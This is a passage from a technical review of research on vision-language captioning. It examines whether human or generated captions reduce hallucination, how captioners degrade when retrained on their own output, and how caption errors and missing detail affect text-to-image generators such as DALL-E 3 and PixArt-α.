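KnowAda shortens captions considerably, so the improvement might come from removing details in general rather than from choosing which ones to remove. To test this, Yanuka and colleagues followed the same procedure for LLaVA-7B but removed information at random. The table shows automatic scores for models trained on DOCCI's human-written captions.

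| Editing | Wrong claims | Coverage | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 33.7% | 109 |
| Random details removed | 34.7% | 23.9% | 55 |
| Unknown details removed | 33.7% | 25.8% | 55 |

Removing details at random lowered the error rate by 12.5 points. KnowAda, which removes the details the model doesn't know, lowered it by 13.5 points and preserved about two more points of coverage. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. Its figures for supported claims are also inconsistent. KnowAda scores 58.9 percent in the table with the random control and 56.9 percent in the main results, for what appears to be the same model. Random removal scores 57.9 percent, so which method scores higher depends on which KnowAda figure is used.

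This result weakens the case that unseen details in particular cause the errors. Random removal deletes some unseen details, since they make up nearly half of the details the questions cover, but it leaves their share of the caption about the same.

Random editing may still discourage guessing in another way. Suppose that 70 percent of laid tables have a fork, that the original captions mention every fork, and that random editing deletes 40 percent of these mentions. A student that can see the forks learns to mention a visible one with a probability of 60 percent. A student that can't see them learns to mention one with a probability of 42 percent for every table. If both students always pick the likelier option, only the one that can see the forks will mention them. Random editing would then reduce guesses more than accurate observations, without any need to test what the student can see.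 Yanuka and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also tried other ways of simplifying the captions, such as cutting whole sentences or asking Gemini to remove difficult details without giving it information about the student. KnowAda balanced supported claims and coverage better than these methods at every threshold they tried. But the random control is a more informative test because its captions were as long as KnowAda's.

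### More accurate human captions, but not more accurate students

Garg and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of PaLI-3 5B, one each on DCI, DOCCI and ImageInWords. Their raters had found the ImageInWords captions more accurate than those in the other two datasets. If a model's accuracy depended only on the accuracy of its training captions, the copy trained on ImageInWords should have been the most accurate.

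The ImageInWords student was slightly less accurate than the DOCCI and DCI students. On images that none of the students had trained on, raters found fewer hallucinations in the DOCCI student's caption in 34 percent of cases and in the ImageInWords student's in 27 percent. In the comparison with the DCI student, raters found fewer in the DCI student's caption in 33 percent of cases and in the ImageInWords student's in 24 percent. However, raters judged the ImageInWords student more specific than the DOCCI student, by 57 to 20 percent. The model seems to have learned to add detail from the longer, more accurate training captions, but not to get that detail right.

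Garg and colleagues also compared human descriptions of 100 images with their student's descriptions of them. Raters preferred the human text on hallucination by 31 points, although the published percentages add up to 106, so the exact lead is uncertain. Raters could find errors in both texts, whereas the human captions in Hirota and colleagues' experiment could not be marked wrong. A student can therefore hallucinate more than the people it learned from, even when its fine-tuning data contains no generated captions.

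Garg and colleagues did not train a student on generated captions of the same images, so their results can't show which source is better. Raters found GPT-4V's captions more accurate than those of the student trained on ImageInWords, by 51 to 26 percent. Onoe and colleagues also found that PaLI 5B fine-tuned on DOCCI gave more detail than GPT-4V but was less accurate. GPT-4V was a more capable model, so both results may be due more to the captioner than to the training text.

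### Spoken descriptions and a stronger student

*Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that human captions can work well. The team set out to train Molmo, an open vision-language model, without using captions from other such models. Annotators described each image aloud for at least 60 seconds, and later for at least 90, covering the objects and their positions, any visible text, the background and small details. They described more in less time by speaking than by typing, and the recordings showed that they had not pasted in a model's answer.

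Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model without access to the images turned the transcripts into captions. The language model could have introduced errors, but the visual information came from people. The dataset has captions for 712,000 images, averaging 196 words each. Its 1.3 million transcripts come from recordings of at least 60 seconds each, which total more than 21,000 hours of speech.

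Deitke and colleagues then had GPT-4o caption the same images and trained another copy of the model on its captions. They scored the students' captions with their cap F₁ measure, which combines precision and recall as HalFscore does. GPT-4o splits each caption into statements and checks them against up to six people's spoken descriptions of the image. Deitke and colleagues also tested the students on 11 benchmarks that mostly consist of questions about images.

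| Training text for the same images | Cap F₁ | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | 45.2 | 76.4 |
| Cleaned-up transcripts | 53.0 | 76.5 |
| Raw and cleaned-up transcripts | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o captions | 52.9 | 77.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the cleaned-up transcripts and GPT-4o's captions, since both are polished written text. Their caption scores differ by only 0.1 points. The full human dataset scored slightly higher on captions, and the GPT-4o captions led to slightly better benchmark results. In a separate test, people preferred the GPT-4o-trained student's answers in 55 percent of comparisons that weren't ties. Only one of that test's ten question categories was about captioning, and a lead of this size could be chance.

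This experiment avoids a weakness of Yanuka and colleagues' comparison because differences in caption length shouldn't distort the result. Molmo's prompt can include a target length, and Deitke and colleagues gave the students the same target when testing their captions. But they published only the combined score for this experiment, which could hide a difference in accuracy.

The scoring could also favour either model. People gave the reference descriptions by speaking about the images, much as the annotators of the training data did, which may help the model trained on human captions. GPT-4o, the judge, may penalise errors less if the other model learned them from GPT-4o's own captions.

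Human captions put LLaVA-7B at a visible disadvantage, but not Molmo. One likely reason is that Molmo processes images in more detail. It divides an image into up to 12 overlapping sections and processes each at full resolution, along with a smaller version of the whole image. When Deitke and colleagues gave it only the smaller version, cap F₁ fell from 54.1 to 46.7.

Molmo also learned from about 70 times as many images as DOCCI's training set contains. Its developers trained every part of the model, including the image encoder, while Yanuka and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. Molmo therefore had more opportunity to learn to recognise the details in its captions. Its developers also randomly disabled parts of the language model's processing of caption words, but not of the image, to make the model rely less on the preceding text. This raised cap F₁ by about one point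 compared with caption training without it. They suggest that it may reduce hallucination, but they did not measure that separately.

The choice of images can matter much more than who writes the captions. A model trained on 158,000 ShareGPT images with captions from GPT-4V and GPT-4o had a cap F₁ of only 36.3, while one trained on 178,000 of Molmo's images with human captions scored 51.6. This gap is not strong evidence for human captions, because training on GPT-4o's captions of Molmo's full image set gave a score of 52.9. Deitke and colleagues attribute that higher score than ShareGPT's to the wider variety of their images and to improvements in GPT-4o. They caution that their test images resemble Molmo's training images more than ShareGPT's.

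The Allen Institute for AI, which led the work on Molmo, has continued to collect data from human annotators. *Molmo2* (2026), which extends the model to video, calls the annotators' contribution "crucial" in its acknowledgements.

### Human and synthetic examples for finding errors

Human data had a clearer advantage in a related task when the number of examples was the same. In *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, Nakada, Saito and colleagues (2025) trained a model to mark the wrong words in video captions. For the human data, annotators marked errors that two video models had made in their captions. For the synthetic data, a language model inserted errors into generated captions, so the correct markings were known without anyone watching the videos.

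The researchers scored the markings with F₀.₅, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. The model scored 55.6 percent with 500 human-annotated examples and 42.5 percent with 500 synthetic ones. It needed about 5,000 synthetic examples to reach 55.8 percent.

Some of the human data's advantage may come from its similarity to the test, which used real errors by the same two video models. Inserted errors may differ from real ones or be easier to spot. The result also doesn't show which data would make a captioner more accurate, because marking an error and avoiding it are different skills. Nakada and colleagues did find that, after training on synthetic examples, the two video models could mark some of the hallucinations in their own captions.

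## What happens when models are trained on their own captions for several rounds?

Training a captioner repeatedly on its own captions can make its text less like human writing. However, no published experiment on ordinary photographs appears to show that hallucinations build up over successive rounds. In one ten-round experiment the text deteriorated, but the researchers did not count false statements. In a four-round experiment that kept the original web text, human raters found slightly fewer hallucinations in later captions. A study of medical reports gives more reason for concern.

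### How the loop works

The basic procedure is simple:

1. A captioner describes a set of real images.
2. The developer fine-tunes the captioner on those images and descriptions.
3. The updated captioner describes the same images, or new ones.
4. The new descriptions become the training data for the next round.

A language model that trains only on its own text gets no new outside information after the first round. A captioner still starts each round with real photographs, so it has another chance to describe them correctly. But the training loss rewards agreement with the previous caption, even when that caption is wrong. Real photographs therefore help only with details that the captioner can detect and uses when it writes captions.

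An invented example shows what can happen to the other details. Suppose that 200 kitchens look alike to a captioner, and that 120 of its captions mention a microwave and one mentions a kettle. Each new version learns the proportions in the previous round's captions exactly and samples its own captions from them. The chance that no caption in the next round mentions a kettle is (1 − 1/200)²⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and if that happens, no later caption will mention one either. The number of captions that mention a microwave typically changes by only about seven per round. Sampling tends to remove rare details, true or false, and to keep common ones. If the captioner instead always picks the likelier option, every caption from the next round on mentions a microwave and none mentions a kettle.

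### What "model collapse" means

Researchers disagree about what counts as model collapse, the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require the error on real data to grow without limit, and some count any increase. Others are based on changes in the output, such as a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases or the appearance of "hallucinated data".

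Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image generator whose error score doubled by the fifth round of training on generated images and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, looking at the same graph, disagreed because it had stopped rising.

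In this literature, "hallucinated data" means output that would not occur among real data. But a hallucinated caption can be an ordinary sentence that is false of its image, such as "A fork lies beside the plate" for a photograph with no fork. A captioner could therefore invent forks more often while its captions, taken as a whole, looked just like human ones.

Researchers also disagree about how experiments should treat the original data. Many well-known experiments discard earlier data after each round and train only on the latest output. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because developers usually add generated data to a growing stock of real data. They argue that adding data this way avoids the most catastrophic outcomes predicted, though they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

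*Model Collapse Demystified* offers a theory that resembles the captioning loop, because the inputs stay real and each model only relabels them for the next. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, studied linear regression, which predicts a number from several input variables. If every round has enough examples, the error after n rounds is approximately

error = error with clean labels + n × σ₀² × d ÷ (T₀ − d),

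where d is the number of input variables, T₀ is the number of examples per round and σ₀² is the variance of the random noise in the labels. In one of their settings, with 300 variables, 600 examples and σ₀ = 0.2, each round adds 0.04. Ten rounds raise the error from about 0.004 to about 0.40. If the amount of data grows in step with the round number, the error grows only logarithmically, but it still grows. This calculation never mixes the original labels back in, so it doesn't contradict the case for keeping real data.

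The theory also suggests that the loss depends on whether the inputs change between rounds. Suppose that the labels have no random noise, but each round has only half as many examples as variables. The first round then loses half of the pattern to be learned. Relabelling the same inputs loses nothing more, whereas using fresh inputs loses half of what remains each time, leaving about a thousandth of the pattern after ten rounds. Recaptioning the same photographs might similarly do less harm than captioning new ones, but the comparison is loose because these regression models are trained from scratch in each round, while a captioner starts with what it has already learned.

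### Ten rounds with BLIP-2

In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) had BLIP-2 caption 1,000 COCO images, fine-tuned all its parameters on those captions and repeated this for ten rounds. For comparison, they trained one copy of BLIP-2 on the human captions in every round and another on the captions that the original BLIP-2 had written. The second copy shows the effect of training for just as long on generated captions that stay the same.

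They tested the models on other COCO images and found several changes:

- Vocabulary grew. After ten rounds, the looped model used about 200 more different tokens on the test images than the model trained on human captions, and about 100 more than the model trained on the original BLIP-2's captions.
- Perplexity, which is higher when words are harder to predict, rose steeply.
- BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which mainly compare a caption's wording with that of human captions, fell further than in the comparison models. So did SPICE, which compares objects, attributes and relations.
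- CLIP-Score improved until round 3 and CIDEr until round 5, and both then declined.

The growth in vocabulary and perplexity is the opposite of what earlier researchers found in text-only models. Hu and colleagues suggest that the variety of the images makes the text more varied. Because CIDEr fell more slowly than the other scores, they also conclude that the captions kept their meaning but became less fluent and grammatical.

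The amount of training probably contributed to the size of the decline. The published settings are 2,000 steps per round with 16 examples per step, or 32 passes through the same 1,000 images in each round and 320 in total. Even the model trained on human captions showed signs of overfitting, so the later decline can't be due entirely to self-generated captions. A developer who makes one pass through millions of images might see a much smaller decline.

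### Why these scores don't measure hallucination

Hu and colleagues did not count hallucinations, and none of their scores can substitute for such a count, so their results can't show whether false statements compounded.

A larger vocabulary could come from correct new details, invented ones or nonsense. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) retrained language models on their own clinical notes for four rounds. Radiology reports and eye-clinic notes both became less useful, even though their vocabularies changed in opposite directions. The vocabulary of the radiology reports shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, while that of the eye-clinic notes, written by a larger model, grew from 11,195 to 37,456. The researchers attribute the growth largely to irrelevant words.

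The scores based on human captions can be low even when a generated caption is accurate. BLIP-2's own captions were much longer than COCO's, and a long, accurate caption shares fewer word sequences with a short human one. SPICE comes closest to checking content, but it also gives no credit for true details that the human captions leave out. The early rise in CLIP-Score suggests that the captions matched the general subject of the images better, but they could still have included more invented small objects.

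The missing test would be fairly easy to run. COCO already has the object lists that CHAIR needs, so researchers could score the captions from all ten rounds without new annotation. They could see whether the per-object error rate rises, and whether it rises more than it does for the model trained only on the original BLIP-2's captions.

### Joining a captioner to an image generator

Hu and colleagues also connected BLIP-2 to the image generator Stable Diffusion. In one arrangement, one model trains while the other stays frozen, meaning its weights don't change. When the generator trains, the frozen captioner writes a new caption for each generated image. When the captioner trains, the frozen generator draws a new image for each generated caption. In the other arrangement, both models train on each other's output.

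The table gives the results after ten rounds. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better. For BLEU-4, higher is better.

| Loop | Image generator (FID) | Captioner (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|
| One model trains alone | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| A frozen partner relabels the data | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models train | 312.5 | 0.009 |

The differences between the image generators are large compared with the published margins of 5 to 8 points. The captioners' results are much less certain because their scores are all close to zero and the margins for the first two rows (0.012 and 0.018) overlap. The advice to keep one model frozen therefore has stronger support from the image generation results than from the captioning results.

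When the captioner is trained on newly generated images, the loop no longer starts from real photographs. If BLIP-2 mentions a fork that isn't in a photograph, Stable Diffusion may generate an image that contains one, making the caption true of the new image. Replacing the photograph with this image removes the false pair from the training data, but it also removes the photograph that could have exposed the error.

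Adding captions from a different model improved BLEU-4 more. When Hu and colleagues mixed in captions from a frozen MiniCPM model, the score after ten rounds was 0.071, versus 0.039 when training only on the original BLIP-2's captions. This fits the earlier advice to use several unrelated captioners, though this result is also about wording.

### Four rounds with the original text kept

*VILA²* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a loop closer to what developers do. The researchers trained a vision-language model called VILA on web data, used it to recaption half of a sample of the web images, and trained a new version on the enlarged data. They repeated this for four rounds. Each version started afresh and received the same instruction data at the end, so errors could pass to the next version only through the captions.

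They also compared adding captions to the original text with replacing it, after one round. Replacing the text lowered the score on POPE, the yes/no test for objects, from 84.2 to 81.0, while placing the two together raised it to 85.0. POPE scores are weak evidence about free-form captions, but the result supports keeping the original data.

Scores on question-answering tests rose for about three rounds and then stopped rising. To assess hallucination, Fang and colleagues asked 11 people to compare captions of 200 images without knowing which round they came from. The raters preferred later captions to round 1 captions in 54.6 percent of comparisons, to round 2 captions in 55.6 percent and to round 3 captions in 48.3 percent. If each figure is based on 200 judgements, its standard error is about 3.5 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. A large increase in hallucination seems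 unlikely, though, especially as the captions grew from about 101 words in round 1 to 126 in round 4.

Raters also preferred later captions to the original web text, by 71.6 percent, even though the web text averaged only 12 words, which left little room for error. They may have marked it down because it had little to do with the picture.

The paper's example, a series of captions of a photograph of Boris Johnson on a bicycle, is less encouraging than its averages. The round 1 caption mentions a basket that isn't there, and later captions omit it. But the captions describe his suit as blue in round 1, and his jacket as grey in round 2 and black in round 3. At least some of these colours must be wrong, so the later captions did not simply keep what the model could see clearly.

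### False reassurance in medical reports

He et al. also ran a loop with vision-language models that write X-ray reports, and the result was much worse. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report is reassuring although the patient has a dangerous condition, tripled to 40 percent. Across their experiments, rare but serious findings such as a collapsed lung disappeared from the generated data.

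Leaving a collapsed lung out of an X-ray report is like leaving the kettle out of a caption, but the consequences are more serious. Most X-rays in a collection don't show a collapsed lung, so omitting it is usually the safer prediction. In a photograph's caption, such an omission only lowers coverage, but a medical report often goes on to state that nothing is wrong, which is false when the lung has collapsed.

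Each round in this experiment trained the original pretrained model only on the previous round's output. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved more variety, but generating more reports did not prevent the decline. The study therefore tests uncontrolled replacement of real data and is less informative about loops like VILA's.

### Why selection adds information

A model's own caption contains only what the model got from the image or its earlier training, so training on that caption mostly makes the model more confident in choices it would have made anyway. Selecting among captions can teach the model more, because keeping one caption and rejecting another adds information about which is better.

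*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) is an early and influential example of this idea. A captioner wrote new captions for web images, and a filter removed any text, original or generated, that did not seem to match its image. The researchers started both from the same pretrained model and fine-tuned them separately on COCO's human captions. They then trained a new model on the remaining text together with human-captioned data.

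The filter rejected 25 percent of the generated captions when the captioner sampled its words and 19 percent when it searched for the most probable wording. Li and colleagues call these rejection rates "noise ratios," though they are not measured error rates. The sampled captions still produced the better student, probably because they were more varied. When the captioner and filter shared most of their weights, the student got worse, and the noise ratio fell to 8 percent because the filter had become less able to spot the captioner's mistakes, not because the captions were cleaner.

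A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that 20 percent of captions contain an error, and that a filter accepts 90 percent of the correct captions and 30 percent of the faulty ones. Errors then remain in

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 7.7 percent

of the accepted captions. If the filter shares the captioner's blind spots and accepts 90 percent of the faulty captions too, the share stays at 20 percent.

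### One round with and without selection

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension*, compared training on captions generated with and without selection. They had two models caption 9,215 COCO images, then trained each model on its own captions. Without selection, each model wrote the words to which it assigned the highest probability. With selection, it proposed several versions of each sentence and a scorer chose one. One scorer used CLIP similarity. Another, VisVM, estimated how well the sentence and those likely to follow it would match the image, so it penalised sentences that tend to lead to later hallucinations. For both models, the researchers also had GPT-4o pick the best of 30 complete captions.

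In the table, the first figure in each cell is for captions the original model wrote with the given method, and the second is for the model trained on such captions. Both come from 500 COCO images outside the training set. For Qwen2-VL-7B with GPT-4o, the paper gives only the second figure.

| Model | Selection | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
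| LLaVA-Next-7B | None | 32.4% → 33.2% | 5.9% → 6.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 27.1% → 30.0% | 5.2% → 5.4% |
| | CLIP | 28.4% → 26.0% | 5.5% → 5.2% |
| | VisVM | 26.2% → 22.6% | 4.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 30.8% → 29.7% | 5.2% → 5.1% |
| | GPT-4o | – → 25.4% | – → 4.0% |
| | CLIP | 27.3% → 23.6% | 3.9% → 3.7% |
| | VisVM | 24.5% → 21.4% | 3.3% → 3.4% |

Training models on their own captions without any selection changed little, as expected. When CLIP or VisVM chose the training captions, the models kept the benefit of that selection even when they later generated captions without the scorer.

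This is also a fairer test of amplification than the one with COCO's human captions, because teacher and student captioned the same new images and neither had human text to copy. Where the paper gives both figures, the per-object rates barely changed, rising by at most 0.4 points. The per-caption rates fell for the CLIP and VisVM students, but part of the drop may be because they mentioned fewer objects. Wang and colleagues report coverage for the search methods but not for the trained models.

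*Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (2025) reports a similar pattern on visual reasoning tests. Training LLaVA-Next on its own unselected captions slightly lowered some scores, while training on selected captions raised them.

Wang and colleagues point out that they needed no outside model for the CLIP and VisVM versions, since CLIP was already part of LLaVA-Next. But CLIP was trained to match images and text on a separate, very large dataset. Its score for a sentence can therefore differ from the language model's, and this difference makes CLIP useful for choosing between sentences.

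### When a model judges its own captions

Some recent methods use the captioning model to check its own captions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, show why this can work. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 500 COCO images, then asked it about each object it had hallucinated. Removing the objects it no longer identified as present lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 49.0 to 36.0 percent, and the per-object hallucination rate from 14.3 to 9.3 percent.

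The same figures imply that the model, when asked about objects it had invented, denied about 39 percent of them and repeated its error on the other 61 percent. The test was also generous, because the researchers used COCO's object lists to decide which objects to ask about. They did not ask about real objects in this test, so it can't show how many correct details the model would also have removed.

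Their training method, OSCAR, turns these judgements into rewards. The model tries different ways of continuing a caption and estimates whether each sentence mentions something absent from the image. It then trains to prefer the best captions over the worst, and the updated model produces the next round's examples. Every round also relies on human labels, so OSCAR is not purely self-rewarding. A complete caption earns a reward for quality only if all its recognised objects appear in COCO's lists.

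Models are also worse at judging the objects they mention towards the end of a caption, where inventions are more common. In all eight groups of captions that *CLOSE* (2026) examines, asking the model about the objects it had mentioned separated real from invented ones less well in the last fifth of the caption than in the first.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) describes a method in which, each round, the model writes a caption, adds false details to a copy and trains to prefer the original. The method needs no judge to pick the worse caption, because it is always the altered copy. But an error already in the original appears in both versions, so the comparison doesn't directly train the model to remove it.

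Results for self-improvement vary widely. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report AMBER benchmark results for two such training methods applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The original model hallucinated in 36.4 percent of its responses. STIC lowered this rate only to 35.8 percent, while SENA lowered it to 20.5 percent but also reduced coverage from 51.0 to 49.4 percent. Their own method uses the model's judgements to steer each caption as it is written, without retraining the captioner, and reached a rate of 20.1 percent with 48.2 percent coverage.

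Over many rounds, the judge's biases may matter more than its early successes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that repeated training on filtered output moves the model towards the knowledge encoded in the verifier. A stricter filter changes how fast the model moves but not where it ends up. The early gains can be large. In the paper's experiments, a small image generator that started with 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining. But if a captioner's judge accepts captions that mention a fork on every laid table, whether or not the image shows one, further rounds of filtering will not remove the invented forks.

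## What do errors in generated captions do to text-to-image models?

False statements in training captions make a text-to-image model follow prompts less reliably, but extra detail in the captions can make up for a fair number of them. Scattered mistakes do relatively little harm, and a few may even make the images more realistic and varied. Regularly using a word for the wrong thing is probably worse, because the text-to-image model learns the wrong meaning.

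### How a caption teaches a generator

Unlike a captioner, a text-to-image model receives the caption as input and learns to produce the image. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which learn in four steps:

1. The training software adds random noise to an image, usually in a compressed form.
2. A text encoder turns the caption into embeddings.
3. The generator receives the noisy image and the embeddings, and predicts the noise.
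4. Training adjusts the generator's weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

The loss for one example is

L = ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²,

where ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the generator's prediction of it, z is the noisy image, t is the noise level and c stands for the caption's embeddings. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes what it predicts to be noise, a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

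Suppose that a caption mentions a fork and the image has none. Instead of learning to write "fork" for such a table, as a captioner would, the generator becomes more likely to draw a table without a fork when a user asks for one. If it reproduces the proportions in its training data, the chance that it draws a requested object is

true mentions of the object ÷ all mentions of the object.

Captions that omit objects may lead the generator to add objects nobody requested. If many captions of tables leave out the forks in the picture, the generator learns that tables often have forks even when the text doesn't mention them.

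### Scattered and regular errors

Most generators also use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt. At each step, the generator predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then combines the two:

ε̂ used = ε̂ without prompt + s × (ε̂ with prompt − ε̂ without prompt).

When s is above 1, the generator favours images for which the caption is especially typical. Roughly, it weights each kind of image by p(image) × p(caption | image)ˢ.

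A hypothetical example shows why this matters. A training set of 100,000 images includes 1,000 that show a microwave, and 900 of those have captions that mention it. Another 100 captions mention a microwave that isn't there. These false captions could be spread randomly across the 99,000 images without a microwave, or they could belong to the only 100 images that show a toaster oven. The table gives the share of generated images that contain a microwave when a user asks for one.

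| Guidance | Errors scattered | Errors on toaster ovens |
|---|---|---|
| None (s = 1) | 90% | 90% |
| s = 2 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| s = 7.5 | over 99.9% | 82% |

Guidance removes the scattered errors because only about one in a thousand captions for any other kind of image contains the word "microwave". It can't remove the toaster ovens because their captions always contain the word. Real generators follow this formula only approximately, but the difference between the two columns should still hold.

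Caption errors most affect what a text-to-image model learns about rare words. If 10 captions correctly name a plant species and 40 others give the same name to different plants, four out of five pictures with that name show the wrong plant. The same 40 mistakes would hardly affect what the model learns about a common word like "flower".

### DALL-E 3 and the invented species

OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in 2023, was an early example of this problem. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues describe training a captioner on image-text pairs, using CLIP's embedding of each image. This captioner tended not to describe details. They then fine-tuned one copy on a small set of captions that described only the main subject, and another on long captions that also covered the background, visible text, style and colours.

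In one example, a photograph of a bathtub has the alt-text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". The short generated caption mentions a white modern bathtub on a wooden floor, and the long one adds three pendant lights, a window and a potted plant. For a picture of rhubarb in a jar, the short caption calls the contents liqueur and the long one describes rhubarb pieces waiting to be pickled, so at least one of the two is probably a guess.

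Betker and colleagues trained three otherwise identical generators on the same images with different captions. One learned only from the original text. The other two learned from 5 percent original text and 95 percent generated captions, which were short for one generator and long for the other. Each generator produced 50,000 images from test captions, and the researchers scored the images with CLIP-Score. Both generators trained on generated captions scored slightly higher than the first when the test prompts were original text, and much higher when the prompts were long generated captions.

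Betker and colleagues conclude that "there is no downside" to generated captions, but their test was poorly suited to finding one. CLIP-Score often misses a single wrong detail. The captioner that wrote the training captions also wrote the long test captions, which favoured the generator trained on its output. And the score compares the generated image with the prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the prompt was true of the original photograph.

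The researchers also tried different proportions of long generated captions. The generator trained on 65 percent did so badly that they abandoned it midway. Among those trained on 80, 90 and 95 percent, higher proportions gave better results, and DALL-E 3 used 95 percent. The remaining 5 percent was original text, meant to stop the generator from adapting too closely to the captioner's habits, such as always starting with "a" or ending with a full stop. Because the generator still worked best with long descriptions, OpenAI had GPT-4 expand users' short prompts.

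DALL-E 3 followed prompts far better than DALL-E 2. On T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects and attributes, it scored 81.1 percent for colour and 80.7 percent for texture, while DALL-E 2 scored 59.2 and 63.7 percent. Betker and colleagues warn that these gains are not due to the generated captions alone, since DALL-E 3 had many other improvements that they did not test separately.

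"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions", the DALL-E 3 paper, reports that the captioner used for the model's training data often invented a plant's genus and species when given a botanical drawing, even when the name was written in the picture. With birds, it invented the species or left it out. DALL-E 3 was in turn unreliable at drawing particular species, and one of the paper's examples of failure is a picture generated from the prompt "Arum dioscoridis". The captioner was also unreliable about where objects were, and DALL-E 3 had trouble with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind".

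Betker and colleagues attribute both weaknesses to the captions. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often the captioner was wrong or train a second generator on corrected names. Rare species would be hard to draw even with perfect captions, because there are few pictures of them. Some of the damage may also come from captions that left the species out, which would leave the generator with fewer correct examples.

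Mixing in more original text might preserve some of these names. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes training a generator with a 50 percent chance of using an image's original alt-text and a 50 percent chance of using one of five generated captions. This improved how well images matched their prompts, and choosing among the five captions at random worked better than always using the one the captioner rated highest. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reports that mixing different kinds of description improved all its measures at once. Both results seem to conflict with the failure of DALL-E 3's 65 percent mix, but the captioners and tests differed, so the best proportion probably depends on the captioner and the test.

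### Separating false statements from missing detail

Captioning models differ in both accuracy and detail, which makes it hard to tell how much harm their errors do. Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024) varied the two separately in *Precision or Recall?*. They started with about 8,000 images from DCI, a dataset of detailed human captions in which each image has a main caption and captions for regions within it. They controlled the amount of detail by adding up to three region captions to the main one, which raised the average length from 55 to 158 tokens.

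To control accuracy, Cheng and colleagues had Llama 2 70B alter some of the texts by changing their content or rearranging their words. The altered texts were usually mostly correct, with a few errors. They then fine-tuned a copy of the generator PixArt-α on each of 20 combinations and tested it on T2I-CompBench. The table gives the average scores, multiplied by 100.

| Unaltered text | Main caption only | 1 region added | 2 regions | 3 regions |
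|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| 25% | 25.7 | 28.3 | 29.3 | 31.4 |
| 50% | 28.3 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| 75% | 29.9 | 32.5 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| 100% | 32.0 | 33.8 | 34.1 | 34.7 |

Scores rise down the columns, as captions become more accurate, and across the rows, as they become more detailed. The rise down the columns is the clearest evidence here that false statements themselves harm a generator, because the captions in each column describe the same parts of the images in similar detail.

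Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than detail. Entirely unaltered main captions produced a score of 32.0, while altered captions with three added regions produced 30.0. But no developer would choose a captioner that makes a mistake in every sentence. Oh and colleagues found errors in 7 to 22 percent of claims. If each sentence made three claims and the errors were independent, about 20 to 53 percent of sentences would contain an error. The rows for 50 and 75 percent are therefore the most realistic.

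In those rows, adding one region caption to the main caption raised the score by 3.1 and 2.6 points. Moving down one row without adding detail raised it by only 1.6 and 2.1 points. Captions with one added region and a quarter of their text altered scored slightly higher than perfectly accurate main captions, at 32.5 against 32.0. These results suggest that a developer can accept some errors in return for much more detail. However, the paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

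False captions lowered the colour score most. With main captions only, it fell from 34.4 when none of the text was altered to 18.4 when all of it was. The score for actions and other non-spatial relations, which relies on CLIP, stayed between 29.5 and 31.0 for all 20 generators. This narrow range is another reason to doubt that the CLIP-Score tests of DALL-E 3's captions could have detected the effect of errors.

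The experiment may understate the harm from a real captioner's errors, because Llama 2 probably altered the texts in many different ways, while a captioner tends to repeat its mistakes. The results also don't include PixArt-α's score before fine-tuning, so they show which captions were better but not whether fine-tuning on the worst ones made the model worse than it was before.

Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion XL on COCO images with captions from three real captioners. They estimated the captions' accuracy by having LLaVA-1.5 check individual claims in 1,000 captions.

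| Captioner | Entities per caption | Accuracy | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.1 | 93.1% | 37.7 | 33.8 |
| LLaVA | 4.9 | 91.1% | 38.4 | 36.5 |
| uform | 6.5 | 83.1% | 37.1 | 32.8 |

BLIP-2's captions led to slightly better scores than uform's, despite containing a third as many entities. LLaVA's captions led to the best scores, although they were a little less accurate than BLIP-2's. This again suggests that a large gain in detail can outweigh a small loss of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that using a LLaVA model as the judge may have made LLaVA's captions look more accurate than they were.

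### When the captions with the most errors worked best

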